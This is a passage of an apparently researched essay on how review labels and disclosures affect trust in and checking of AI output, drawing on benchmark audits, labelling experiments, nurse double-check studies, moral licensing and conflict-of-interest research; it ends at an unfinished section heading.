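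Some models got past the flaws because they had seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the field's entire gain over those six months. The original engineers couldn't have prevented this, because companies later trained models on public code that contained the answers. A review that was sound when it was done can be a poor guide to the same material a year later, as when medical guidelines change after an answer has been reviewed.

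OpenAI stopped reporting the scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later the same year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the tasks to be broken. A separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

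By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. This was partly because some tests accepted incomplete fixes. An audit that looked only at failures, as the earlier one did, would tend to miss that kind of flaw. An audit of reviewed AI answers has the same weakness if it covers only the answers that drew complaints.

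### An exam whose reviewers did not have to verify the solutions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, on subjects from abstract algebra to the bones of hummingbirds. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) state in the abstract of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that each question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". But according to the methods section, the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full accuracy of each solution, because many questions were so specialised. Reviewers concentrated instead on whether each question followed the guidelines.

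Contributors first tried their questions on leading AI models, and only questions the models got wrong went forward. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 submissions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each submission one to three reviews, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

Filtering for difficulty also selects questions with wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question looks hard and passes the filter. Suppose that only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that all of those passed. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 submissions, or 16%, before any human reviewed them. The filter raised p, the share of items that were wrong before review, and the organisers then asked reviewers for a check that was unlikely to bring it back down.

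The organisers later had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions in full. After a round of corrections, they estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research or were misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

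Estimates of the share of disputed questions differ largely because of how many experts have to object. On a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* puts the share at about 18% when several reviewers discuss each case, and at 25% when a single dissenting reviewer is enough. The organisers have a fair reason for preferring the lower figure, which is that sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. But 18% is still a lot for questions that are supposed to have unambiguous answers.

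The largest audit came from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and passed only 668 unchanged. They revised 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain because the team lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them. Many revisions fixed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which has no effect on a model's score, so these figures do not mean that nearly three-quarters of the exam was wrong.

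The scores give a better estimate of how much of the exam Zhai and colleagues changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on the questions where they changed the problem or the answer, and by 10 points on the whole text-only exam. If its scores on the other questions stayed about the same, the changed questions make up roughly 26% of that exam. The results for most of the other models give nearly the same share. In one of the changed questions, the answer key was based on a rounding quirk of computer hardware mistaken for a mathematical property, so the correct answer, exactly 1, was counted as wrong.

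Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find bad questions and suggest repairs, which could have shifted the answer key towards the answers models tend to produce. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it, because people readily accept AI suggestions.

The corrections barely changed the models' ranking. Gemini 3 Pro led before and after, with its score rising from about 40% to 48%. Anyone who used the exam only to compare models was not badly misled. But the organisers presented the low scores as evidence that AI was markedly behind human experts and that models were overconfident, and both claims depend on a correct answer key. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28, because some of its apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the original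 key had marked wrong.

A later description of the review omitted its caveat. In February 2026, a month after the organisers published the 15.4% estimate, Texas A&M University (2026) told readers that experts had ensured each question had "a single, unambiguous, verifiable answer". This is close to the wording of the abstract, and the writer may not have read the methods section. Labels on AI output can omit caveats in the same way, for instance when a web page quotes an answer as "physician-reviewed" although the doctor only skimmed it.

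*Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it tests models, now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam under "Legacy Evaluations" and includes a set called HLE-Diamond in the company's current index. The exam's organisers have promised a version that they will keep updating as people report errors.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key eventually attract attention because many models attempt every question and the companies that make them want to know why they fail. Most reviewed AI output lacks this check. A patient who receives one wrong answer with a green tick has nothing to compare it with, so the error could last much longer, even though the review was no better than the benchmark's.

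### What marking some items does to the rest

A mark can also change what people believe about items without it. If a social media site puts warnings on some false stories, readers may assume it has checked the others and found them accurate. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in 2020. In their first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the marked headlines by about 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and raised belief in the unmarked ones by about 1.1.

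Some of that increase can be reasonable. Suppose a feed contains six real photographs and six AI-generated images, and the site correctly labels three of the AI images. Six of the nine unlabelled images are real, so someone who trusts the labels should give an unlabelled image a 67% chance of being real, up from 50% without labels. But they would also give that higher chance to the three unlabelled AI images.

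In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

Both labels lowered belief in the marked images by about 9 points out of 100. Belief in the unmarked images rose by 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.1). A perfectly informed reader could have justified a rise of 17 points, but participants didn't know how many of the posts were fake. The rise was 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images, though the second figure could be due to chance. So the experiment found a spillover, but it didn't establish the harmful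 kind, in which a missing label makes people more likely to believe a fake, and it was too small to rule that out.

Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on how many of the fakes get a label. Let w be the fall in belief when a fake is labelled, s the rise when it isn't, and m the share of fakes that the site labels. Average belief in fakes falls as long as mw is greater than (1 − m)s, which means that m must exceed

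s/(w + s).

The threshold is about 17% using the overall figures from the Instagram experiment and about 26% using those from Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment. These are rough guides, because the spillover probably changes as labels become more or less common. Pawelczyk and colleagues also argue that the ratio isn't all that matters, since a tiny increase in belief could add up across the enormous amount of material that no platform will ever label.

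*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of harm, from a survey of 1,354 people about claims illustrated with images. As intended, AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images.

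In both cases, people seem to have treated a statement about where a picture came from as a statement about whether the claim was true, although a picture's origin doesn't settle that. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call this overreliance on the labels. The result differs from the Instagram result partly because the question was different. A real news photograph does show something that happened, so people were right to believe it more, but a false claim beside a real photograph is still false.

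All these marks were warnings, while a review label is an endorsement. The closest parallel is a notice that an answer is still unchecked, such as CataractBot's question mark. If a fault kept a hospital's notice off some unchecked answers, patients could easily assume those answers had been approved. The proposed notice for AI-written posts in China, saying that nobody had verified them, would carry the same risk for every post it missed.

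One remedy is to mark both kinds of item. Pennycook and colleagues also tested a version in which some headlines carried a "Verified" label and others carried warnings, and this removed the implied truth effect. Readers no longer had to guess whether an unmarked headline had passed a check or never been checked. CataractBot similarly marked each answer with either a question mark or a tick. A service that ticks only reviewed answers relies on people to notice when a tick is missing and understand why it matters. Most of the people who read about preprints did not do this until somebody told them.

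## How a disclosed review changes later checking

A mark that changes what people believe about an answer can also change how hard they look for mistakes in it. This matters most when the next reader is supposed to check the answer, such as an editor who receives a fact-checked draft or a doctor who opens a note a colleague has approved.

A later checker may find fewer errors for several reasons. The work may seem finished. The checker may also work less hard than they would alone because the earlier reviewer shares responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. The first verdict may influence the second, an effect called anchoring, so that "10 days" looks right because a surgeon has already approved it. Or the checker may reason correctly that few errors remain and that the time is better spent elsewhere.

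When a disclosed review weakens later checking, the remedy depends on the cause. Giving people feedback on the errors they miss should reduce social loafing, but it may not help with anchoring, which can affect even someone who is trying hard. Hiding the first verdict prevents anchoring but also removes information that could save time. Choosing to check less because the output has already been reviewed is a problem only if the checker overestimates the first review.

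### Checking after a robot

Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. About half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with its findings marked in red, and had to catch whatever it had missed. The researchers had staged the robot's inspection. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they took.

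The boards came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks and missed five in the last. On average, people working after the robot found 3.3 of those five (missing about 34%), compared with 4.2 (missing 15%) for people working alone.

Yet both groups seemed to work equally hard. They uncovered about 90% of each board, and their time per image fell from about 19 seconds to 11 as they gained practice. Neither area nor time differed significantly between the groups. Both groups also said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot looked at the boards without fully taking in what they saw. They cite a study in which people using an automated aid opened the information that exposed its error, but didn't notice the error and couldn't say afterwards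 what they had seen.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The statistical tests of time and area covered only the first three blocks, but the misses came in the fourth. The p-value for the difference in defects found, 0.029, appears to come from a one-sided test. The researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

The groups also had very different experiences before the last block. People working alone had found about 19 defects in every 80 boards, while people working after the robot had searched 240 boards without finding any defect it had missed. Rare errors are easy to overlook even when nobody has checked before. To separate the effect of rarity from that of the disclosed inspection, an experiment would need another group that received equally clean boards without hearing about any earlier inspection.

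Because the first checker was a machine, the result applies to human review only by analogy. It also doesn't show that the first inspection did harm. In the last block, the robot and the person together found about 22 of the 24 defects, assuming people left the robot's correct marks in place, whereas a person working alone would typically find about 19. The later checker's attention can fall considerably before a labelled review does net harm.

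### When the first checker is a person

Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. The decline in checking could be social loafing or a reasonable response to a reliable colleague.

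Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) comes closer to isolating shared responsibility, because the partners monitored an automated system together and didn't receive each other's finished work. People who expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the two partners did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, and two together did better than one.

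Two partners can catch more failures than one person, even if each catches 25% fewer than they would alone. Suppose a person working alone catches 80% of failures and each partner catches 60%. If the partners' misses are independent, they catch 84% between them. But an advantage that small is hard to detect, and it disappears if both tend to miss the same failures.

Economists would call this free-riding. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues that it can make a system with more checkers less reliable. As a simple illustration, suppose that checks never fail and that each person thinks having an item checked is worth five times the effort. Someone working alone checks everything. With two people, neither wants to check an item that the other will check. If they can't coordinate, in equilibrium each skips 20% of items at random, so 4% go unchecked. With three people, about 9%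 go unchecked.

A later checker who sees a review label knows, without guessing, that somebody else claims to have checked the output. Because real reviews miss errors, it is dangerous to treat that review as perfect and skip the later check. Skipping it would be right if the claim were true and reviews never missed errors.

According to a 1993 meta-analysis that Cymek and colleagues cite, people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when they expect a co-worker to do well, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. A doctor who rereads a message a colleague has approved is often in all three situations.

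Not every experiment finds that people perform worse with a partner. In a 2020 study by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or alongside a person or a robot. They worked as fast and as accurately with a partner as alone, although those paired with a robot tended to report less effort. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* quotes Cymek as saying that two pilots monitoring a cockpit dashboard each reduce their effort, but this remark is weaker evidence than an experiment.

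### Double checks of medication

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The original researchers doubted that this difference, roughly one error per 1,160 medicines, mattered clinically.

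*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that 7 of 21 pairs of nurses in a simulation noticed a planted error when they double-checked, compared with 2 of 22 when one nurse checked. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance, and two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the error. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors.

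Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop making double checks mandatory. Westbrook's team watched nurses give more than 5,100 doses to children in an Australian hospital. Policy required an independent double check, in which two nurses check separately, for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses did this for about 1% of those doses. For 93%, they shared information as they went, so the second nurse could hear the answer before checking it. Error rates were about the same with and without a double check.

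This fits the idea that people anchor on a colleague's answer, but it doesn't show that double checks are useless. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. Nurses skipped or cut short only 231 of the 3,563 mandatory checks, and the doses involved may have differed from the rest.

Much of what hospitals call double-checking may not include a second check. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as the prescription and the label on the bag. By that definition, a nurse who just nods when a colleague reads out the dose hasn't checked it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids safely, staff performed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles.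 A nurse who skips steps for these reasons isn't necessarily relying on the first nurse's work.

Westbrook's team also ran a simulation with 82 nurses in which the double checks really were independent. Pairs caught 77.7% of the planted errors, and nurses checking alone caught 66.3%. Westbrook also writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs, but this figure refers only to the nurse who checked first, knowing that a colleague would check next. The result shows that the prospect of a later check can weaken an earlier one, but not that a completed check weakens the next.

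If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were independent, they would catch 88.6% together. The actual pairs achieved about half of that gain. The shortfall could be due to loafing or to errors that both nurses found hard to see. Experienced nurses benefited most, catching 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

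Westbrook also cites a 2024 study of a children's intensive care unit in the United States that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months among 4,417 children. This is reassuring, but other safety improvements during the same period could have hidden a small harm. By contrast, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, found that medication errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. Hospitals may double-check under different conditions, so this association doesn't prove that the checks prevented harm.

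### Second opinions on AI advice

The person deciding can also receive a second check as an opinion to weigh against the AI's. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments that tested this with online workers in the United States. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw the verdict of another worker, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer.

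In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, or rejecting correct advice. When the other workers agreed with the AI about three-quarters of the time, participants followed its wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its correct advice about 6 points more often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

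Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the AI. If second opinions reduce overreliance by o and increase underreliance by u, they make people more accurate only when the share of AI advice that is right is below

o/(o + u).

With these figures, the threshold is about 66%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the trade would have lowered participants' accuracy by about 1.6 points.

Participants seem to have treated disagreement as stronger evidence that the AI was wrong than it actually was. Workers who usually agreed with the AI agreed on 82% of the reviews it got right and 60% of those it got wrong, so when one of them disagreed, the AI was right 57% of the time. When a worker who rarely agreed with the AI disagreed, the AI was right 74% of the time, almost the same as its overall rate. Disagreement from either kind of worker made participants much less likely to follow the AI.

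Seeing another worker agree with the AI did not make participants rely on it more. When the AI was wrong and the other worker agreed with it, participants followed it somewhat less often than people who saw no second opinion. This counts against the fear that any endorsement makes people complacent. But even the workers who agreed most often still disagreed with the AI on about a quarter of the reviews, which regularly reminded participants that it could be wrong. The result may not apply to patients who see a green tick on every answer, because they get no such reminder and because a surgeon has more authority than an anonymous online worker.

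Most participants can't have read the film reviews properly. Each review was nearly 300 words long, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, or under nine seconds per review. The results therefore describe people who relied mostly on cues. These people may resemble hurried readers of AI output, but the results are weak evidence of how a careful checker would use a second opinion.

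In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues attributed the same opinions to either another worker or another AI, and the source did not significantly affect reliance. In the German experiments, people followed a banker's advice more than an AI's, but there the human adviser replaced or supplemented the only opinion available. The word "human" may matter less when people can compare two opinions.

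The third experiment let people choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Overall, people with this option still rejected more of the AI's right advice and did not follow significantly less of its wrong advice. The exception was 31 people who asked at least once and received opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI. They followed 47% of its wrong advice, compared with 61% for matched people without the option, and did not reject significantly more of its right advice. This is promising, but the group is small, and people who ask for help may differ in ways the matching missed.

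Nurses in the Australian hospital showed a similar pattern when policy made the second check optional. They requested one for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may know when a dose needs another look, or the nurses who ask may be more careful.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of AI advisers and found that people conformed most when all the advisers agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform but did not reliably improve decisions. On tasks about criminal reoffending and dating, people were more accurate when the panel was unanimous. Disagreement helps only if the person deciding can work out who is right, and a label such as "reviewed by a physician" doesn't even show whether the physician disagreed with the AI's draft.

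### How often ordinary users check

Most people who use AI aren't told to check its output, but some do anyway. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed real chatbot conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. In 28.7% of 368,644 replies to answers containing a checkable claim or recommendation, users visibly questioned the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation, or by disputing it.

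This figure measures visible scrutiny, not the share of errors users catch. It leaves out users who check an answer elsewhere without saying so, and it includes users who wrongly dispute a correct answer. It also hides large differences between conversations. In the tenth of longer conversations where users were most sceptical, they questioned at least 70% of the answers.

The chatbots often invoked authority without giving users much to check. An automated search found references to research, experts or other outside authorities in 31.9% of answers, but a small manual audit suggests the true share was nearer 21%. Only 1.33% of answers included a web address. Users questioned answers that invoked authority somewhat more often than other answers, so these references didn't seem to stop users from doubting the answers. But chatbots may cite experts more on contentious subjects, which users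 tend to question anyway. Saying that experts support a claim is also different from saying that an expert has reviewed the answer.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured whether people used the evidence behind an AI's advice. People who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the evidence less (−0.29). The second correlation is modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in evidence use. It could mean that trust discourages checking, or that people who check find reasons to trust the AI less.

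In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research relevant to AI systems that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service chatbot. They distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers rarely separate. A customer can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured the doubting or checking that was supposed to explain it.

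Blanchard and colleagues argue that marketing a tool as "already vetted" invites people to treat its output as checked. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment that tests it. They report that general warnings have weak effects. For example, medical students who read that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. Telling people where an AI tends to fail looked more promising, because it told them where to check.

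People who have to approve AI output may still think it doesn't need checking. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a tool that drafts literature reviews and makes the researcher approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. Of 63 people who used it for about 15 minutes, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without additional human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust the unchecked summaries more.

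The average rating was 3.02, the lowest for any positively worded question, so most users were not very enthusiastic about skipping the check. Islam and colleagues also relied on what people said, without measuring whether they checked, and had no comparison group using the tool without compulsory approval. The survey shows that compulsory approval can coexist with high trust in unchecked output, but it does not show that compulsory approval creates this trust.

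### When it makes sense to check less

Checking less can be sensible. If a reviewer has removed most of the errors, a later checker who starts again as though nobody had looked will waste time. In Lijo's search model, where an error takes m minutes to find on average, a later checker can stop sooner if a reviewer of the same skill has already caught a share d of the errors. The time saved is

m ln(1/(1 − d)) minutes.

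In Lijo's example, where 20% of drafts are wrong, a later checker would need 16 minutes per draft without an earlier review. If a reviewer has already caught 75% of the errors, the checker saves about 7 of those minutes. If the reviewer has caught only 25%, the checker saves less than a minute and a half.

In the formula, the time saved equals the time the reviewer would have needed to catch that share of the errors, so a 20-second review justifies about 20 seconds less checking by someone equally skilled. A faster or more expert reviewer can justify a larger saving. The saving should be smaller if the later checker is looking for problems the reviewer couldn't have found, such as an interaction with tablets that only the patient's own doctor knows about.

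A fall in the number of corrections by later checkers doesn't prove neglect. *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration* (Mayer, 2023) describes experiments in which people took turns adjusting a judgement, such as a location on a map. Later contributors changed it less often and by less. They didn't know their place in the chain or whether anyone had adjusted the judgement before, so they can't have been deferring to an earlier review. They probably changed less because there was less left to correct.

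Time spent checking can also overstate how carefully people check. The people who inspected circuit boards after the robot apparently spent as long as those who worked alone, yet missed more defects. If they saved mental effort, the saving didn't free any measurable time for other work.

A better test would give people identical errors and vary what they hear about the earlier review. Sensible checkers would check almost as carefully after a review that catches 25% of errors as after no review, and much less carefully after one that catches 95%. People who cut back equally after both are responding to being told that a review took place, not to its quality. It also matters what they check less. If a reviewer has only compared the doses with official guidance, a later checker can reasonably spend less time on doses, but not on missing warnings.

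*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. But some loss of accuracy can be worthwhile if it saves enough time. In Lijo's example, a missed error takes up 590 more minutes than one caught in time. If a label saves a later checker two minutes per answer, it saves time overall only if it causes the checker to miss fewer than one extra error in every 295 answers.

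## How disclosure changes the behaviour of reviewers and publishers

In Westbrook's simulation, nurses who knew that a colleague would check after them were less likely to detect errors. A disclosed review could have the same effect on the people who produce and publish AI output, because they also know that somebody else is checking.

Psychologists have proposed moral licensing as a second reason for people to become less careful. The idea is that doing something good makes people feel freer to behave worse afterwards. If this is right, managers who have announced that a physician reviews every answer will feel that they have done their duty, and might then stop auditing samples of answers or let the chatbot answer questions about drug doses that it used to pass to staff.

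It wouldn't take much of this to cancel the benefit of a weak review. If the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the benefit disappears once the chatbot's own error rate has grown by a factor of

1/(1 − d).

If 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong at first and the reviewer catches 25% of the errors, the benefit of review is gone once harder questions raise the chatbot's error rate to 26.7%. If the reviewer catches 75%, the error rate would have to rise to 80%.

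### The evidence for moral licensing

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) made the idea prominent with three experiments. In one, people who had the chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In another, people who could first choose a woman or an African American for a job were later more willing to express a preference that others might see as prejudiced.

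In 2015, Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had just done something good would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The studies averaged about 80 people each. If the true effect were 0.31, a study of that size would detect it a little over a quarter of the time, so a literature full of positive results is suspicious. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) checked whether researchers had published their successes but not their failures. They started from a newer meta-analysis with an average effect of 0.32 and corrected its mistakes, including an effect of about 0.5 recorded as more than 3. This left 76 independent results with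 an average effect of 0.27.

Kuper and Bott then adjusted for publication bias in two ways. The first relies on small studies being imprecise, so that only a large effect reaches statistical significance. If journals favour significant results, the less precise studies they publish will show larger effects, and extending that trend gives an estimate of what a perfectly precise study would find. This estimate was −0.05, or essentially no effect. The second method estimates how much less likely researchers are to publish a result that isn't statistically significant and corrects the average accordingly, which gave 0.18. They think the lower figure may be too low and the higher one too high.

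Large replications have mostly been disappointing. Monin and Miller's original effect was 0.87, according to *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), but a multi-site replication with 3,134 people found 0.15. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the hiring experiment with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero when participants chose between candidates of different ethnicities, and it reversed when they chose between men and women.

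These researchers chose which study to repeat, so they might have picked a weak one. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (*Moral Licensing*, 2024) avoided this problem by drawing studies at random from the literature and repeating them with two and a half times as many people. In the original studies, 73% of the findings showed licensing. In the replications, 2 of 25 did, one of them only marginally significant. Another 5 showed the opposite effect, in which people who had done something good went on to behave better. The other 18 showed no clear effect.

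The replications by Xiao and colleagues and Donnelly and colleagues took place online, which may matter because moral licensing seems to depend on being observed. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 people and compared those where participants were observed with those where they were not. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when participants knew that others would see their responses and about zero when they were unobserved. Rotella and colleagues argue that people allow themselves a small lapse because a good reputation lets them get away with it, so the effect fades when nobody is watching.

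A review label is a public announcement, so it could count as observed behaviour, the one category where moral licensing still seems to occur. But the estimate for that category comes from only 11 results and 546 people, and plausible values range from zero to 0.79. The theory also fits publishers poorly, because a good reputation helps excuse lapses that others can see, and a company that quietly stops auditing its chatbot has little need for an excuse.

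Ferguson and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that licensing was reliable in studies that measured how much people did something bad, such as cheating (an effect of 0.25), but not in studies that measured whether people did less of something good. Releasing dangerous advice is arguably like cheating, but cancelling an audit is more like giving less to charity.

Moral licensing now looks weak on average and may not exist in many settings, so it is a poor basis for predicting that a review label will make a publisher careless. The experiments also tested individuals, usually over a few minutes, while a publisher's safeguards depend on budgets and committees. None of the experiments involved AI output, so applying their results to review labels is an inference.

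### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Research on conflicts of interest comes closer, because it examines how professionals behave after telling clients something about their advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in full.

Some of the 147 students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were clients, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's suggestion and earned more for accurate estimates. One group of advisers also earned more when their clients were accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when clients guessed too high. The clients of some of these advisers saw a note in large type disclosing how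 the adviser was paid.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Advice above adviser's own estimate | Client's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client is accurate | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| Client guesses high, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| Client guesses high, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Clients became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the increase. The advice rose by $4, while the average gap between the advice and the client's estimate grew by only about $2.50.

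The coin jar experiment was flawed because students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved a client's estimate closer to the true value. Cain also reports a second experiment, which used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh and gave its 261 participants much better information. Advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when they didn't disclose it and $255,394 when they did, so disclosure increased the overstatement by about 40%.

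A later direct replication with houses again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed. It found that disclosure had little effect on clients' estimates, though across the two experiments combined, clients earned less when advisers disclosed.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel less obliged to restrain themselves once clients have been warned, which is a form of moral licensing. They may also exaggerate their advice to make up for how much they expect clients to discount it.

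Neither explanation transfers easily to a review label. A conflict-of-interest disclosure warns the client, while "reviewed by a physician" reassures the reader, so the publisher has no reason to exaggerate to overcome scepticism. An AI disclosure label is closer to a conflict-of-interest disclosure, especially if it adds that AI can make mistakes. Staff who have printed that warning may feel that readers share the responsibility for checking. A label that mentions both the AI and the review could therefore give a publisher two excuses, that the reader knew the risk and that a doctor had reviewed the text.

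Warnings offer weak protection. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some learned that whoever supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, and others that the suggestion was random. None of the warnings significantly reduced the suggestion's influence. Experts can be just as unresponsive. In *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article, Maderer (2019) reports that when authors disclosed conflicts of interest to a journal's reviewers, the reviewers' recommendations and ratings of the research didn't change.

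### When disclosure makes advice better

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can reduce advisers' bias as well as increase it, depending on what they think their role demands. Disclosure reminds them of the prevailing norm. Their advice improves if that norm is to put clients first and gets worse if it is to look after themselves. Similarly, a surgeon named as the reviewer of an AI answer might be reminded of their duty to patients, while a contractor paid for each approval might be reminded of their financial interest in approving it.

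Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of such encouraging results. They discuss two experiments in which disclosure reduced bias, one where advisers could build a reputation and another where clients could punish them. In both, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so advice outside it was plainly a lie. In the second, a client only had to choose to impose sanctions, and the system automatically penalised every liar.

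Real advisers can usually claim an honest mistake, often truthfully. Cain and Banker mainly argue that most bias in medicine is unintentional, so a doctor may sincerely believe that the convenient answer is right.

This objection applies especially to reviewing AI output. For instance, the surgeon's approval of a head bath after 10 days didn't show whether the surgeon had been careless or just held a laxer view. A reviewer who wants to get through a queue of messages has a strong incentive to find a plausible draft acceptable, and can do so without deciding to be careless.

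Competition between advisers may help in cases where punishment can't. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested another version of the coin-jar task, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They suggest that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. But patients rarely choose a hospital for the accuracy of its chatbot, and couldn't easily measure that accuracy.

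### Readers who feel they have to comply

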